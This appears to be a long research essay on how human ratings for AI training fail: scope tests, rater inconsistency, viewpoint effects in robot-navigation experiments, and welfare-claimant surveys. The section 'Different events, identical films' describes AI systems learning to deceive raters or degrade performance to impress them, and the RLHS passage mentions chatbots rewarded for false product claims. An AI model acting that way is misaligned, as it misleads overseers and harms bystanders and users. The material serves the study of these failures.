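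In 1994, Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such a test. Haab and colleagues found little support for treating the test as decisive. Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran an adding-up test in 2015 and reported that the responses failed it. Whitehead criticized their analysis, and they alleged 12 mistakes in his criticism. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), he accepts one but says that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged, and that most of the other 11 are standard practice.

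The same three economists also disagree with members of the BP survey team about ordinary scope tests. The panel required an adequate response to the size of the damage but gave no figure. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) dispute the three economists' reading of this requirement in *On the adequacy of scope test results*. Whether the 12 percent rise for the BP survey's longer list of injuries passes the test therefore depends on what an economist considers adequate.

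A developer that adds up ratings of single encounters may get a different total from one that asks about the encounters together, just as a government may when it values coasts one at a time. A rater may consider one robot passing close to a pedestrian trivial and give it 2 points out of 100 for harm. A pedestrian who meets forty robots on the way to work might find the walk much worse than the sum of forty such ratings suggests, or might stop noticing the robots after the third. The developer would have to ask about the whole walk to find out which.

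### What rankings leave out

Most AI ratings can't be used in a scope test, because a choice between two options doesn't record how much the rater prefers one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this missing information can prevent a developer from finding the best system, however many comparisons it collects.

In their example, one language model corrects a dangerous error in its answer to a medical question, an improvement worth 100 units. A second model leaves the error in place but has slightly better style in two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. Raters who compare the answers one pair at a time prefer the second model twice and the first model once, although the second model's two improvements are worth only 0.4 units in total.

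The proof starts by assuming that some training method uses only rankings and always picks the best available model. There are two models to choose from, which differ in their answers to just two requests. The first model answers request 1 better, and the second answers request 2 better. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares far more about request 1 and the other far more about request 2. Both collect the same rankings, so the method must pick the same model for both. That model is the wrong one for one of the developers, so no such method can exist.

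Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences as those of a single developer. The problem therefore arises even when people don't disagree, and including bystanders among the raters would not remove it.

The proof assumes that a rater always picks the option they prefer. With the Bradley-Terry formula, how often raters choose an option gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. But Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both comparisons come out near 100 percent, so the formula treats them as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair. A reward model can learn from similar pairs, but it can't recover a difference in importance that didn't affect the choices. In the earlier pooling example, doubling the bystanders' loss hardly changed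 the robot's behaviour for the same reason.

Researchers used a method from contingent valuation, asking labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. They collected judgments on more than 25,000 pairs of answers from five labellers, which took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than asking for a simple choice. One experiment compared two systems that differed on only three requests, so labellers could also say which system they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the labellers' preferred system in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices alone. In a larger test with real ratings, the stated amounts improved results on the important cases but worsened them on questions of style.

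The labellers paid nothing, so hypothetical bias may affect their answers. The bird study also suggests that a labeller might offer as much to prevent an error that harms one person as to prevent one that harms a thousand. Whitfill and Slocum checked the spread of the amounts, looked at examples of high and low ones, and measured how well a model could predict them. None of these checks varied the size of a harm while keeping everything else the same.

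Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each labeller's dollar amounts by the spread of those amounts, to make labellers comparable. A labeller who answers $1, $2 and $3 then looks the same as one who answers $10, $20 and $30. This is sensible if the second labeller just uses bigger numbers, but it hides a real difference if that labeller has noticed a more serious harm.

### Harm scores for similar requests

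A direct scope test of AI ratings would change only the number of people harmed and measure whether the harm scores rise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead compared how the same raters scored very similar material in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score language models' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful a request is, from 0 to 100.

The researchers used a text-similarity program to find pairs of nearly identical texts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about the typical variation in one person's scores for similar items. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms.

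The PluriHarms figure overstates error because some of the matched requests really differed in how harmful they were. The matches came from seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in each of the other four, one request was more harmful. The table gives average scores, with the more harmful request second in those four pairs.

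| Subject of the two requests | Difference | Average harm scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | Wording | 6 and 6 | 0 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | Wording | 48 and 49 | 1 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | Wording | 65 and 80 | 15 |
| Winning children's trust online | Aged 14–16, or under 12 | 80 and 86 | 6 |
| A story about cruelty to a cat | Less or more graphic | 68 and 74 | 6 |
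| Objects people use for self-injury | With or without a stated safety purpose | 63 and 68 | 5 |
| A school's records of its pupils | Grades only, or more personal details | 28 and 51 | 23 |

In all four pairs with a real difference, the average rose as expected, so the group as a whole passed a weak scope test. But rewording the reactor request moved the average more than three of the four real differences did. Some of that shift may be reasonable, since one version includes the phrase "ignoring alarms," which may sound more reckless. Scores near 86 out of 100 also have little room to rise.

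Individual raters did less well than the averages suggest. When one of two requests was more harmful, raters scored it more than 15 points higher in only 27 percent of pairs. They scored the two requests within 15 points of each other in 65 percent of pairs, and scored the more harmful one more than 15 points lower in 8 percent. (These figures follow the definitions in the paper's appendix, which differ from those in its main text.) The 27 percent amounts to 106 pairs, all of them among the 240 that the researchers had classed as inconsistent in the first count, even though these raters had seen the difference the researchers expected.

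The pairs that differ only in wording are better evidence of error. In these pairs, 17 percent of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one version of the reactor request and 0 to the other.

In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases where someone had given different scores to exactly the same exchange. They attributed 25 of these to non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. For example, one rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot. One such rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater was thinking about. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent and classified them by their own interpretation,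 so the counts do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistency affects the overall result. They divided the PluriHarms raters at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests.

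The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift from removing these raters, but the analysis gives them as the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size and scored the same requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The change in verdicts matters more to a developer, because a safety system may have to either answer a request or refuse it.

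Inconsistent raters were more lenient on average, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove their influence, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. A developer also could not easily screen these raters out in advance, because their demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

The consistent raters scored the requests as more harmful than the full group did, but part of this difference may be arithmetic. A person who scores nearly every request at 100 has little room to be inconsistent and also has a very high average. That person may have thought carefully about each request, or may give 100 to any request that mentions a reactor. The higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the requests are more harmful than the full group thought.

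Suppose that a close pass deserves a harm score of 60, based on what it did to the pedestrian. One rater sees the film three times and gives it 20 each time. Another also sees it three times and gives it 40, 60 and 80. A consistency filter would keep the first rater, who is 40 points too low, and remove the second, whose average is correct, leaving ratings that are identical but less valid than the original set.

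Removing inconsistent raters improves validity only if the remaining raters are closer to the truth, and the PluriHarms data contain no independent measure of harm to check this against. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. A developer might still prefer the stricter verdicts as a precaution, since wrongly allowing a dangerous request can be worse than wrongly refusing a safe one. That choice about which mistakes to risk needs a separate justification.

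### The same choice on another day

Repeating a question distinguishes firm disagreement from indecision, which look alike in most rating data. If raters split evenly between two options, each half may firmly hold its view, or all of them may be undecided.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and how many elderly people depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, but the researchers changed the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

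The larger of two studies analysed 52 people. In three easy cases, where almost everybody favoured the same patient, people gave their usual answer about 99 percent of the time. In three controversial cases, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time. Only five people never changed their answer in any of the six cases. An earlier study of 19 people found smaller differences between easy and controversial cases.

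Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. Respondents took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). They also had a window for confirming each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. Their answers were least stable when the two patients scored about equally on the features that mattered to the respondent.

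Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Models from different sessions with the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs on average. Models of two different people agreed on 73 percent, although they were trained on more data. Models of an imaginary person who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89 percent, because 60 answers are too few for a model to learn the rule exactly. About half of the disagreement between one person's sessions therefore comes from the small amount of data, and the rest suggests that people weigh the features somewhat differently from day to day.

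Some instability is harmless. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people waver when two options seem about equally good to them, and they then lose little by their own standards whichever they pick. This argument is weaker when they are choosing for someone else. A participant may be torn between two patients, but both patients' lives still depend on the choice. Similarly, a rater may find two films of a robot nearly equal because the rater did not notice the difference that mattered to the pedestrian.

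### Beliefs about what the machine can do

Ratings of the same clips can also change when raters learn something about the machine. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, the car followed the same route and obeyed the law, but drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw neither.

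People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving. Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crashes gave the more cautious rating is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other did. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, so the experiment does not show which video changed people's ratings. The analysis covered 46 people per group, after the researchers removed many participants who failed attention checks, and it used only answers that people were extremely confident about.

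This kind of inconsistency can be reasonable. Driving fast along a cliff road is a good choice for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a driver who sometimes swerves. A rater who sees only a few seconds of driving has to guess what the car would do next and what would happen if it repeated the manoeuvre. The error lies in a false belief about the car, and a rater who holds that belief firmly will still give stable answers.

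Dandekar and colleagues simulated a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater assumed it did. At three of the four levels of randomness, the agent did best when the rater's assumption was correct. When the agent moved at random half the time, a rater who assumed it never did taught it to walk too close to the cliff.

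The researchers recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the system currently does. They warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate ratings by hiding failures. Raters who see only a delivery robot's successful runs may consider a gap of thirty centimetres safe, while a pedestrian who has seen one of these robots mount the kerb has reason to disagree.

A developer can also influence ratings through the question it asks. One experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changes only this question, to try to get people to judge clips the way the training method assumes, for instance by the quality of the decisions in a clip or by the outcome those decisions are likely to lead to. This could make the ratings easier to learn from, but it would help a bystander only if the standard raters apply reflects the bystander's interests.

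### Consistent and wrong

Inconsistency limits how accurate a measure can be. In the standard theory of psychological tests, reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. If the errors are random, a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If a rater's repeated scores correlate at 0.49, for example, those scores can correlate at most 0.7 with the actual harm. Averaging the scores of many raters raises this limit, but even perfectly consistent scores may not correlate with the harm.

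Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeating questions can't detect raters who misunderstand what they are supposed to judge. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will consistently answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. A rater who takes "harmful" to mean "likely to cause an injury" will give every frightening near miss a low score, even if the developer repeats the instructions on another day or rewords them.

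Such a rater could pass every test described above. They might score a robot that comes within ten centimetres of a pedestrian as worse than one that comes within thirty, and frightening two pedestrians as worse than frightening one. They might also know how well the robot steers. But if they don't know that the pedestrian was partly deaf and never heard the robot coming, they will still underestimate how bad the encounter was, and other raters who watch the same film will probably agree with them. To discover the mistake, the developer would need information from the pedestrian or from someone who knows how the encounter affected them.

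## Experiments on what a recording leaves out

Researchers can measure part of the error in judging an encounter from a film. They can show people the same event from different positions, or compare an outsider's guess with the rating given by the person who was there.

Many robot developers rely on outsiders' views. In *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), 70 people in Italy, Spain and France rated robots from flat animations, chosen to draw attention to speed and distance. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), participants watched clips of about ten seconds and said how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

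### One path seen from three places

In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the viewer's position matters. In their virtual-reality scene, two groups of three pedestrians walk towards each other while a robot moves through them. Each of 24 participants watched the same robot paths from directly overhead, from the position of the pedestrian nearest to the robot, and from that of the pedestrian farthest away. The robot came within 0.95 metres of the nearest pedestrian and 2.53 metres of the farthest.

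In one version, the robot followed a path from a conventional planning program. In another, it followed a path from a program that had learned in simulation, and changed lanes earlier. In the third, it took the learned path and nodded its head at the participant. After each of the nine combinations, participants used a seven-point scale to rate the robot's sociability (how warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly it seemed) and disturbance (how scary, creepy, uncanny and weird it seemed). The table gives the average ratings.

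| | Overhead | Farthest pedestrian | Nearest pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance, conventional path | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.80 |
| Disturbance, learned path | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.51 |
| Disturbance, learned path with nod | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.91 |
| Sociability, conventional path | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.15 |
| Sociability, learned path | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Sociability, learned path with nod | 3.99 | 4.71 | 4.48 |

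Across the three versions, disturbance ratings averaged 2.26 from overhead and 2.74 from the nearest pedestrian's position. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), with an effect size of about 0.45, or a little under half the typical spread of the ratings. Sociability ratings were lower from the pedestrian's position, but not significantly (p = 0.21).

Participants gave almost the same disturbance ratings from the overhead view as from the farthest pedestrian's position (p = 0.81). An overhead film may therefore be a fair guide to how the robot seems to someone two and a half metres away, but it understates the disturbance to the person closest to the robot. Immersion alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the farthest position was just as immersive as the nearest. A developer who averages over all six pedestrians could easily overlook an error that mainly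 affects one of them.

Judging by the averages, the error seems to differ between paths, so it could change how they rank. Seen from overhead, the nodding robot was the least disturbing of the three, but seen from the nearest place it was the most disturbing. The differences between paths are small enough to be chance, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm this reversal. At the nearest place, the nod significantly raised sociability, from 3.50 to 4.48, but didn't reduce disturbance. A developer that asked raters only how friendly the robot seemed could conclude that a nod makes up for passing close.

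Participants who were more anxious about dealing with robots gave lower sociability ratings, and this anxiety accounted for 39 percent of the variation between people. Agrawal and colleagues found no such link for disturbance ratings, though with 24 participants they could have missed a weak one. Sociability ratings may therefore depend more on who the raters are than disturbance ratings do.

The participants were young, with an average age of 27, and average disturbance stayed below 3 out of 7 even at the nearest place. The robot was also virtual. Agrawal and colleagues chose virtual reality because it let them repeat each path exactly and isolate the effect of the viewpoint, but they acknowledge that a real robot's sound, physical presence and apparent danger might provoke stronger reactions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how an older pedestrian with poor balance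 would feel.

### A touch on the foot

Some events are almost invisible on video, whatever the rater's attitude. In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022) had people walk past a real robot in five standard situations and answer a few questions immediately afterwards. In one run, a participant and the robot met at a blind corner, and the robot briefly drove onto the participant's foot. The participant strongly disagreed that the robot had moved to avoid them and disagreed that it had stopped to let them pass.

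Pirk and colleagues remark that an outside observer would hardly notice the contact. They did not ask any observers, so their remark is a plausible judgment about one incident, not a measured error rate. The questionnaire's questions about the blind corner also did not cover whether the robot had touched the person. Someone who was there can report such an event, but may need an open question to do so.

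### Guessing another person's rating

Agrawal and colleagues asked people to rate the robot, not to estimate how the nearest pedestrian felt. Raters told to think about that pedestrian might allow for the camera's distance. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) tested how well outsiders make such estimates in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*.

The researchers first had 60 people follow a robot guide through a virtual warehouse. The robot sometimes led them efficiently towards the destination, sometimes spun on the spot and sometimes went the wrong way. The researchers repeatedly paused the scene and asked the followers to rate, on five-point scales, how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. The recordings and ratings form a dataset called SEAN Together.

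The researchers then took two eight-second recordings from each follower and asked 100 people online to guess the follower's ratings. Ten people judged each recording in each of three formats: an animated copy of the follower's face, an overhead diagram of everyone's movements, or both. The table gives the percentage of guesses that matched the follower's rating exactly.

| Rating to guess | Face only | Overhead diagram only | Both |
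|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 19 | 40 | 42 |
| Surprise | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Clear intentions | 21 | 37 | 41 |

Random guesses matched about 20 percent of the time, so the face alone hardly helped anyone guess the exact rating. With the diagram, guesses about competence were off by about one point on average, compared with about 1.75 points for random guesses. The outsiders learned something from the movements, but they still missed the follower's exact rating more than half the time.

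Zhang and colleagues paid these outsiders a bonus of 12.5 cents for every correct guess. The bonus rewarded agreement with the person who had the experience, not with the majority, so the remaining errors are hard to attribute to indifference.

Some of those errors were avoidable. A computer model given the same kind of movement data matched the followers' competence ratings 52 percent of the time, although it had trained on more than two thousand other ratings, including some by the same followers. So the recordings contained clues that people overlooked or misread. Other errors may have been unavoidable, because a follower's rating is somewhat unstable and two people can rate the same spin differently. When the model and the outsiders differed widely, the outsiders tended to do better in unusual scenes, such as when somebody got in the robot's way.

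Outsiders were better at recognising a poor rating than at guessing the exact number. Zhang and colleagues grouped ratings into low and not low, and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The score for competence rose from below 0.3 on the full scale to 0.69 with the two groups. Part of this rise occurs because guessing between two categories is easier than guessing among five. The result still suggests that outsiders are more useful for finding bad encounters than for measuring how bad they were.

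The robot was guiding the followers, so they were its users, and nobody asked them whether it had frightened or hurt them. A similar test for bystanders would need their own reports of discomfort. *Bi3* (2026), a dataset of encounters with robots, includes such reports from 57 participants, which researchers could compare with outsiders' guesses.

### When outsiders and a model make the same mistake

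*STARS* (2026) uses SEAN Together to train and test a model of social interaction. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to design better robot behaviour. The second paper's program predicts whether a follower will consider the robot competent. If it predicts a poor rating, it looks for a similar movement that should earn a better one.

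To test the program, Diehl and colleagues showed overhead videos of the original and altered movements to 80 people online. These raters guessed, on a five-point scale, how competent the robot had seemed to the person following it. One group of 40 saw ten scenes in which the program had correctly predicted a low rating. Their average guess was 1.96 for the original movements and 3.59 for the altered ones, which Diehl and colleagues describe as an improvement of 83 percent.

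No follower experienced the altered movements, so the only evidence of improvement is the outsiders' guesses. The researchers couldn't know how a follower would have responded, so they left the follower's path unchanged, which created a growing gap between the robot and the follower in some videos. In one of the 20 scenes, the altered movements took the robot toward a wall.

The other 40 raters saw ten scenes in which the program had wrongly predicted a low rating. Diehl and colleagues counted only ratings of 4 and 5 as high, so the followers in these scenes must have given the original movements at least a 4. The raters' average guess was 2.69, at least 1.3 points too low. Diehl and colleagues take the low guesses as a sign that these movements, too, may need correcting for an average user. But the raters were supposed to guess the followers' opinions, and the followers had been satisfied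 with the movements.

The program and the raters may have made the same mistake because they relied on similar evidence. A robot that turns away from its goal looks incompetent from overhead, while the follower may see that it is avoiding somebody. These ten scenes were selected because the program had failed on them, so they probably exaggerate how wrong outsiders usually are. But they illustrate why agreement between human raters and an AI judge is weak evidence when both have seen the same recording.

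### Films and live encounters

*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared watching an encounter with a robot to taking part in one. The study divided 160 people equally among four groups. One group met a real robot in a laboratory, one steered a figure through a simulated copy of the laboratory, one watched videos of the real encounters, and one watched videos of the simulated ones. Perceptions of the robot differed between the real and simulated settings, and between taking part and watching.

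The people who met the real robot had responded to flyers or heard about the study from others, while the rest came from an online platform, so some of the difference could be due to who took part. An earlier experiment that Tsoi and colleagues describe avoids comparing real and simulated robots, because everyone saw a simulation. In that experiment, people who watched a video considered the robot more competent than people who interacted with it did.

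Other comparisons found more agreement. In the pilot study *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, the same people experienced a robot fetching an object both live and on video, and their preferences and opinions showed moderate to high agreement between the two. The researchers still warned that video should not replace live trials. Someone who has seen the robot in person can also draw on that memory when watching the video, which a remote rater cannot do.

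In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) filmed from a passer-by's viewpoint as a four-legged robot waited at a closed door, and asked 385 people online to imagine that they were the passer-by. In one version the robot only waited, and in the other it turned its head towards the passer-by and asked for help with the door. The researchers then staged both versions live, at the same door, with 26 other people.

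| | Robot waits silently | Robot turns and asks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived social intelligence, online (of 5) | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| Perceived social intelligence, live (of 5) | 3.43 | 3.95 |
| Online viewers' agreement that they would have acted like the person in the video (of 5) | 3.37 | 4.38 |
| People who opened the door, live | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

Online and live participants ranked the two versions the same way, which is good evidence that a film can support a simple comparison. It is less clear whether viewers could have predicted how many people would help. An average agreement of 3.37 for the silent robot might lead a developer to expect a fair amount of help, but only one person in 13 opened the door. The two measures use different scales, so Hauser and colleagues could compare the order of the results but not their size.

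Several features of this study made agreement likely. The film took the passer-by's viewpoint, the location was the same, and the difference between the two versions was obvious. The robot was asking for a favour, so the film didn't have to convey danger or pain. Even so, some live participants missed the head movement and only heard the request, while the videos were made to show viewers the encounter as planned.

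Failing to find a difference between two settings is weaker evidence than finding that their results match. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024), people did an assembly task beside a robot, either in a laboratory or in a simulation. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how much the robot disturbed them, but the difference in how they rated the statement that the robot's movements made them uncomfortable was close to significant. Of these measures, discomfort matters most to a bystander, so a larger study would be needed before treating the two settings as equivalent.

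### Different events, identical films

The experiments above measure particular errors. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse theoretically what happens when raters see only part of what a system does. They assume that a rater watches the recording, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Two events that produce the same recording must then get the same rating.

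Suppose that a delivery robot's camera faces forwards. When the robot overtakes someone quickly, its rear wheel clips their heel one time in five, out of the camera's sight. Let waiting have a value of 0, a clean pass a value of a = 1 and a pass that clips a heel a value of b = −9. If a rater believes that the chance of an unseen contact is p, the film of a quick pass is worth

$$V = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

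A rater who assumes that nothing happened off camera sets p to 0 and values every quick pass at 1, including those that hurt someone. The true average value of a quick pass is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. The robot therefore learns that passing quickly is better than waiting by 1, when it is actually worse by 1.

The robot might also be able to pass carefully. This takes longer but never touches anyone, and has a true value of 0.8. The rater can see the delay but not the avoided injury, so the three options end up in the wrong order.

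| | True value | Value to a rater who assumes no hidden contact |
|---|---|---|
| Pass quickly | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pass carefully | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Training on these ratings rewards whatever looks best to the raters, so the robot learns to stop being careful, even if it has no intention to deceive.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training of this kind fails to find the best behaviour, the resulting system must have at least one of two faults. It may lead raters to overestimate it more than they would the best system, as the quick robot does. Or it may perform its task less well in order to make a better impression, for instance by stopping for a long time whenever a person comes into view, even if that person is walking away.

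A developer can reduce the problem by finding out what raters believe about the part they can't see. If raters know that one quick pass in five clips a heel, they value the film at −1, and the robot learns not to pass quickly. But the developer still can't tell why they dislike it. The value −1 fits both raters who like clean passes and hate injuries (a = 1, b = −9) and raters who mildly dislike every quick pass and don't care about the injury (a = b = −1). A guard over the wheel would solve the problem for the first group but change nothing for the second.

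Collecting ratings under a different belief about the contact rate can separate these explanations. If raters learn that the rate has fallen to one in 20, the first group's value rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5, while the second group's stays at −1. This test works only if somebody has measured the contact rate, which requires a sensor on the wheel or a report from the people the wheel hit.

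### Judging after the consequences

Another remedy is to show raters the consequences of an AI system's advice before they rate it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice immediately may reward a chatbot for claiming that a product has the feature they want, and discover only after buying it that the claim was false. The researchers therefore had a language model simulate the likely consequences before collecting feedback. In a study with human users, chatbots trained this way helped people achieve their goals better and earned higher satisfaction than chatbots trained on immediate feedback.

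The shopper, as a user, eventually finds out whether the advice was good. A delivery company's records may end when the groceries arrive, and by then the pedestrian with the bruised heel is out of view. To give raters hindsight about bystanders, the company would have to keep filming after the robot has passed, or ask the pedestrian. Simulating the consequences wouldn't help if the simulation left out the injury. A language model given only the front camera's footage would have to guess about the heel, as the raters do.

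Hindsight also doesn't solve the earlier problem that near-unanimous choices reveal little about the size of a loss. Suppose that a longer film shows every clipped heel, and that the reward model gives clean passes a score of 1 and waiting a score of 0. If passing clips a heel one time in five, the robot will prefer to wait only if the score for a clipped heel is below −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose a film with a clipped heel over one of waiting about twice in a hundred comparisons if its score were −4, and about once in eight thousand if it were −9. With a hundred comparisons, the developer could easily mistake one score for the other.

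Raters who know the outcome may also judge the behaviour by that outcome rather than by how risky it was. Four out of five quick passes end well, and a rater who sees a pedestrian walk on unharmed may approve of a dangerous manoeuvre. Showing a representative set of outcomes for the same manoeuvre would be fairer than showing each pass with its own outcome.

### What no recording can supply

A camera at the nearest pedestrian's eye level would correct much of the error that Agrawal and colleagues measured. A sound recording could show whether the robot was audible over the traffic, and a longer film could show someone limping or crossing the road to avoid the next robot. A developer can also add written facts, such as that the pedestrian is partly deaf. All of these give the rater information that the pedestrian had or that would help explain the pedestrian's reaction.

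More vivid recordings are not necessarily more accurate. A close-up of a wheel and an ankle, like the dramatic photographs that worried the 1993 panel, could make a harmless pass look alarming. A developer should therefore compare ratings of the new film with reports from people who were there, rather than assume that higher harm scores are more accurate.

However good the film is, the rater knows that the wheel will not hit them and, once the film has ended, that it did not hit the pedestrian either. This may not always make raters too lenient. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may find virtual robots more discomforting than real ones, so a fixed correction for the missing danger could make the ratings worse.

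Repeated encounters are also hard to reproduce. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers met a robot five times in a row, and their average comfort neither rose nor fell. But 20 of them were already familiar with mobile robots, and five trials in one session are very different from meeting robots on every walk to work. A developer could show a rater forty clips, but the rater would be doing a paid task and would not be delayed on the way to an appointment.

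The people in these experiments also agreed to take part. Zhang and colleagues later approached passers-by on a university campus, but only the 45 who agreed to follow the robot gave ratings. A volunteer can usually stop the experiment, but a pedestrian who meets a robot may have no other route to the bus stop. If part of the harm is that nobody asked the pedestrian's permission, a rater can learn this from a film without being put in the same position.

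Agrawal and colleagues mention a method that comes closer, in which researchers stop people in a public place just after a natural encounter and ask them about it. One such study questioned pedestrians about a cleaning robot at a train station. The pedestrians had not signed up to meet a robot. However, researchers still hear only from people willing to stop and answer, and someone who was frightened or late may have walked on.

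## Surveys that put the same question to affected people and outsiders

Film experiments test how people judge a few seconds of behaviour, while surveys can cover decisions with longer effects, such as whether someone receives a welfare benefit or which diseases a health service treats first. If affected people and outsiders answer the same question, researchers can measure how much their answers differ. Researchers can also ask each group to guess the other's answers, which tests proxy judgment directly.

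### Faster decisions or more wrongful refusals

Governments use AI to decide benefit claims because it is faster than officials, but systems designed to catch fraud can also refuse people who are entitled to the money. The agency uses the system, and the claimant is a bystander who did not choose it. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked claimants and non-claimants how they would weigh speed against wrongful refusals.

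Their first study surveyed 987 people in the United States, 20 percent of whom were claiming benefits. Participants read that an official would take eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly refuse 5 to 30 percent more claims. For each of the 36 combinations, participants marked their preference from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered from their own position, and the others had to take the position of the other group.

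The second study surveyed 1,462 people in the United Kingdom about Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes. Nearly half of them were receiving it. The wait for an official was four weeks. The AI program shortened it by up to three weeks but increased wrongful refusals by up to 20 percent. This time, people who guessed the other group's answers earned three pence for every guess within five points of that group's average. With 20 questions, they could add at most 60 pence to their basic fee of £1.60.

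| Average, in points out of 100 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants less willing than non-claimants to accept AI | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low |

All but the last of these errors are statistically significant, so British claimants predicted the other group without detectable bias. Claimants in both countries were on average less willing to accept the AI program in every combination. Telling some British participants that claimants could appeal to an official made no significant difference.

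Non-claimants adjusted little when they imagined being claimants. In the United States, their own answers were 5.9 points above the claimants' answers and their guesses at those answers were 6.4 points above, so imagining the claimants' position brought them no closer. In the United Kingdom, where they were paid for accuracy, their guesses closed about a quarter of the gap. When claimants guessed non-claimants' answers, they closed most of the gap in the United Kingdom but only about a fifth in the United States, so being a claimant did not always help people understand non-claimants.

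An earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), is named for people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. In that version, the researchers describe the American analyses as exploratory because they registered predictions beforehand only for the British study. The British results supported their prediction that non-claimants would guess badly, but not their two other predictions, about the relative weight of speed and accuracy and about distinct types of respondent.

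### How much the difference matters

A gap of six points out of 100 is modest. When British participants were asked about an AI program that was as fast and accurate as an official, the standard deviation of their answers was 28.7 points, about five times the gap between the groups. Many claimants must therefore be more willing to accept AI than many non-claimants. The American gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points and was largest when the AI program was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate.

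An agency that relies on a representative survey can misjudge what claimants want, even if the gap between claimants and everyone else is modest. If claimants are 20 percent of the population and their average is 5.9 points below everyone else's, the national average is 4.7 points above the claimants' average but only 1.2 points below the non-claimants'.

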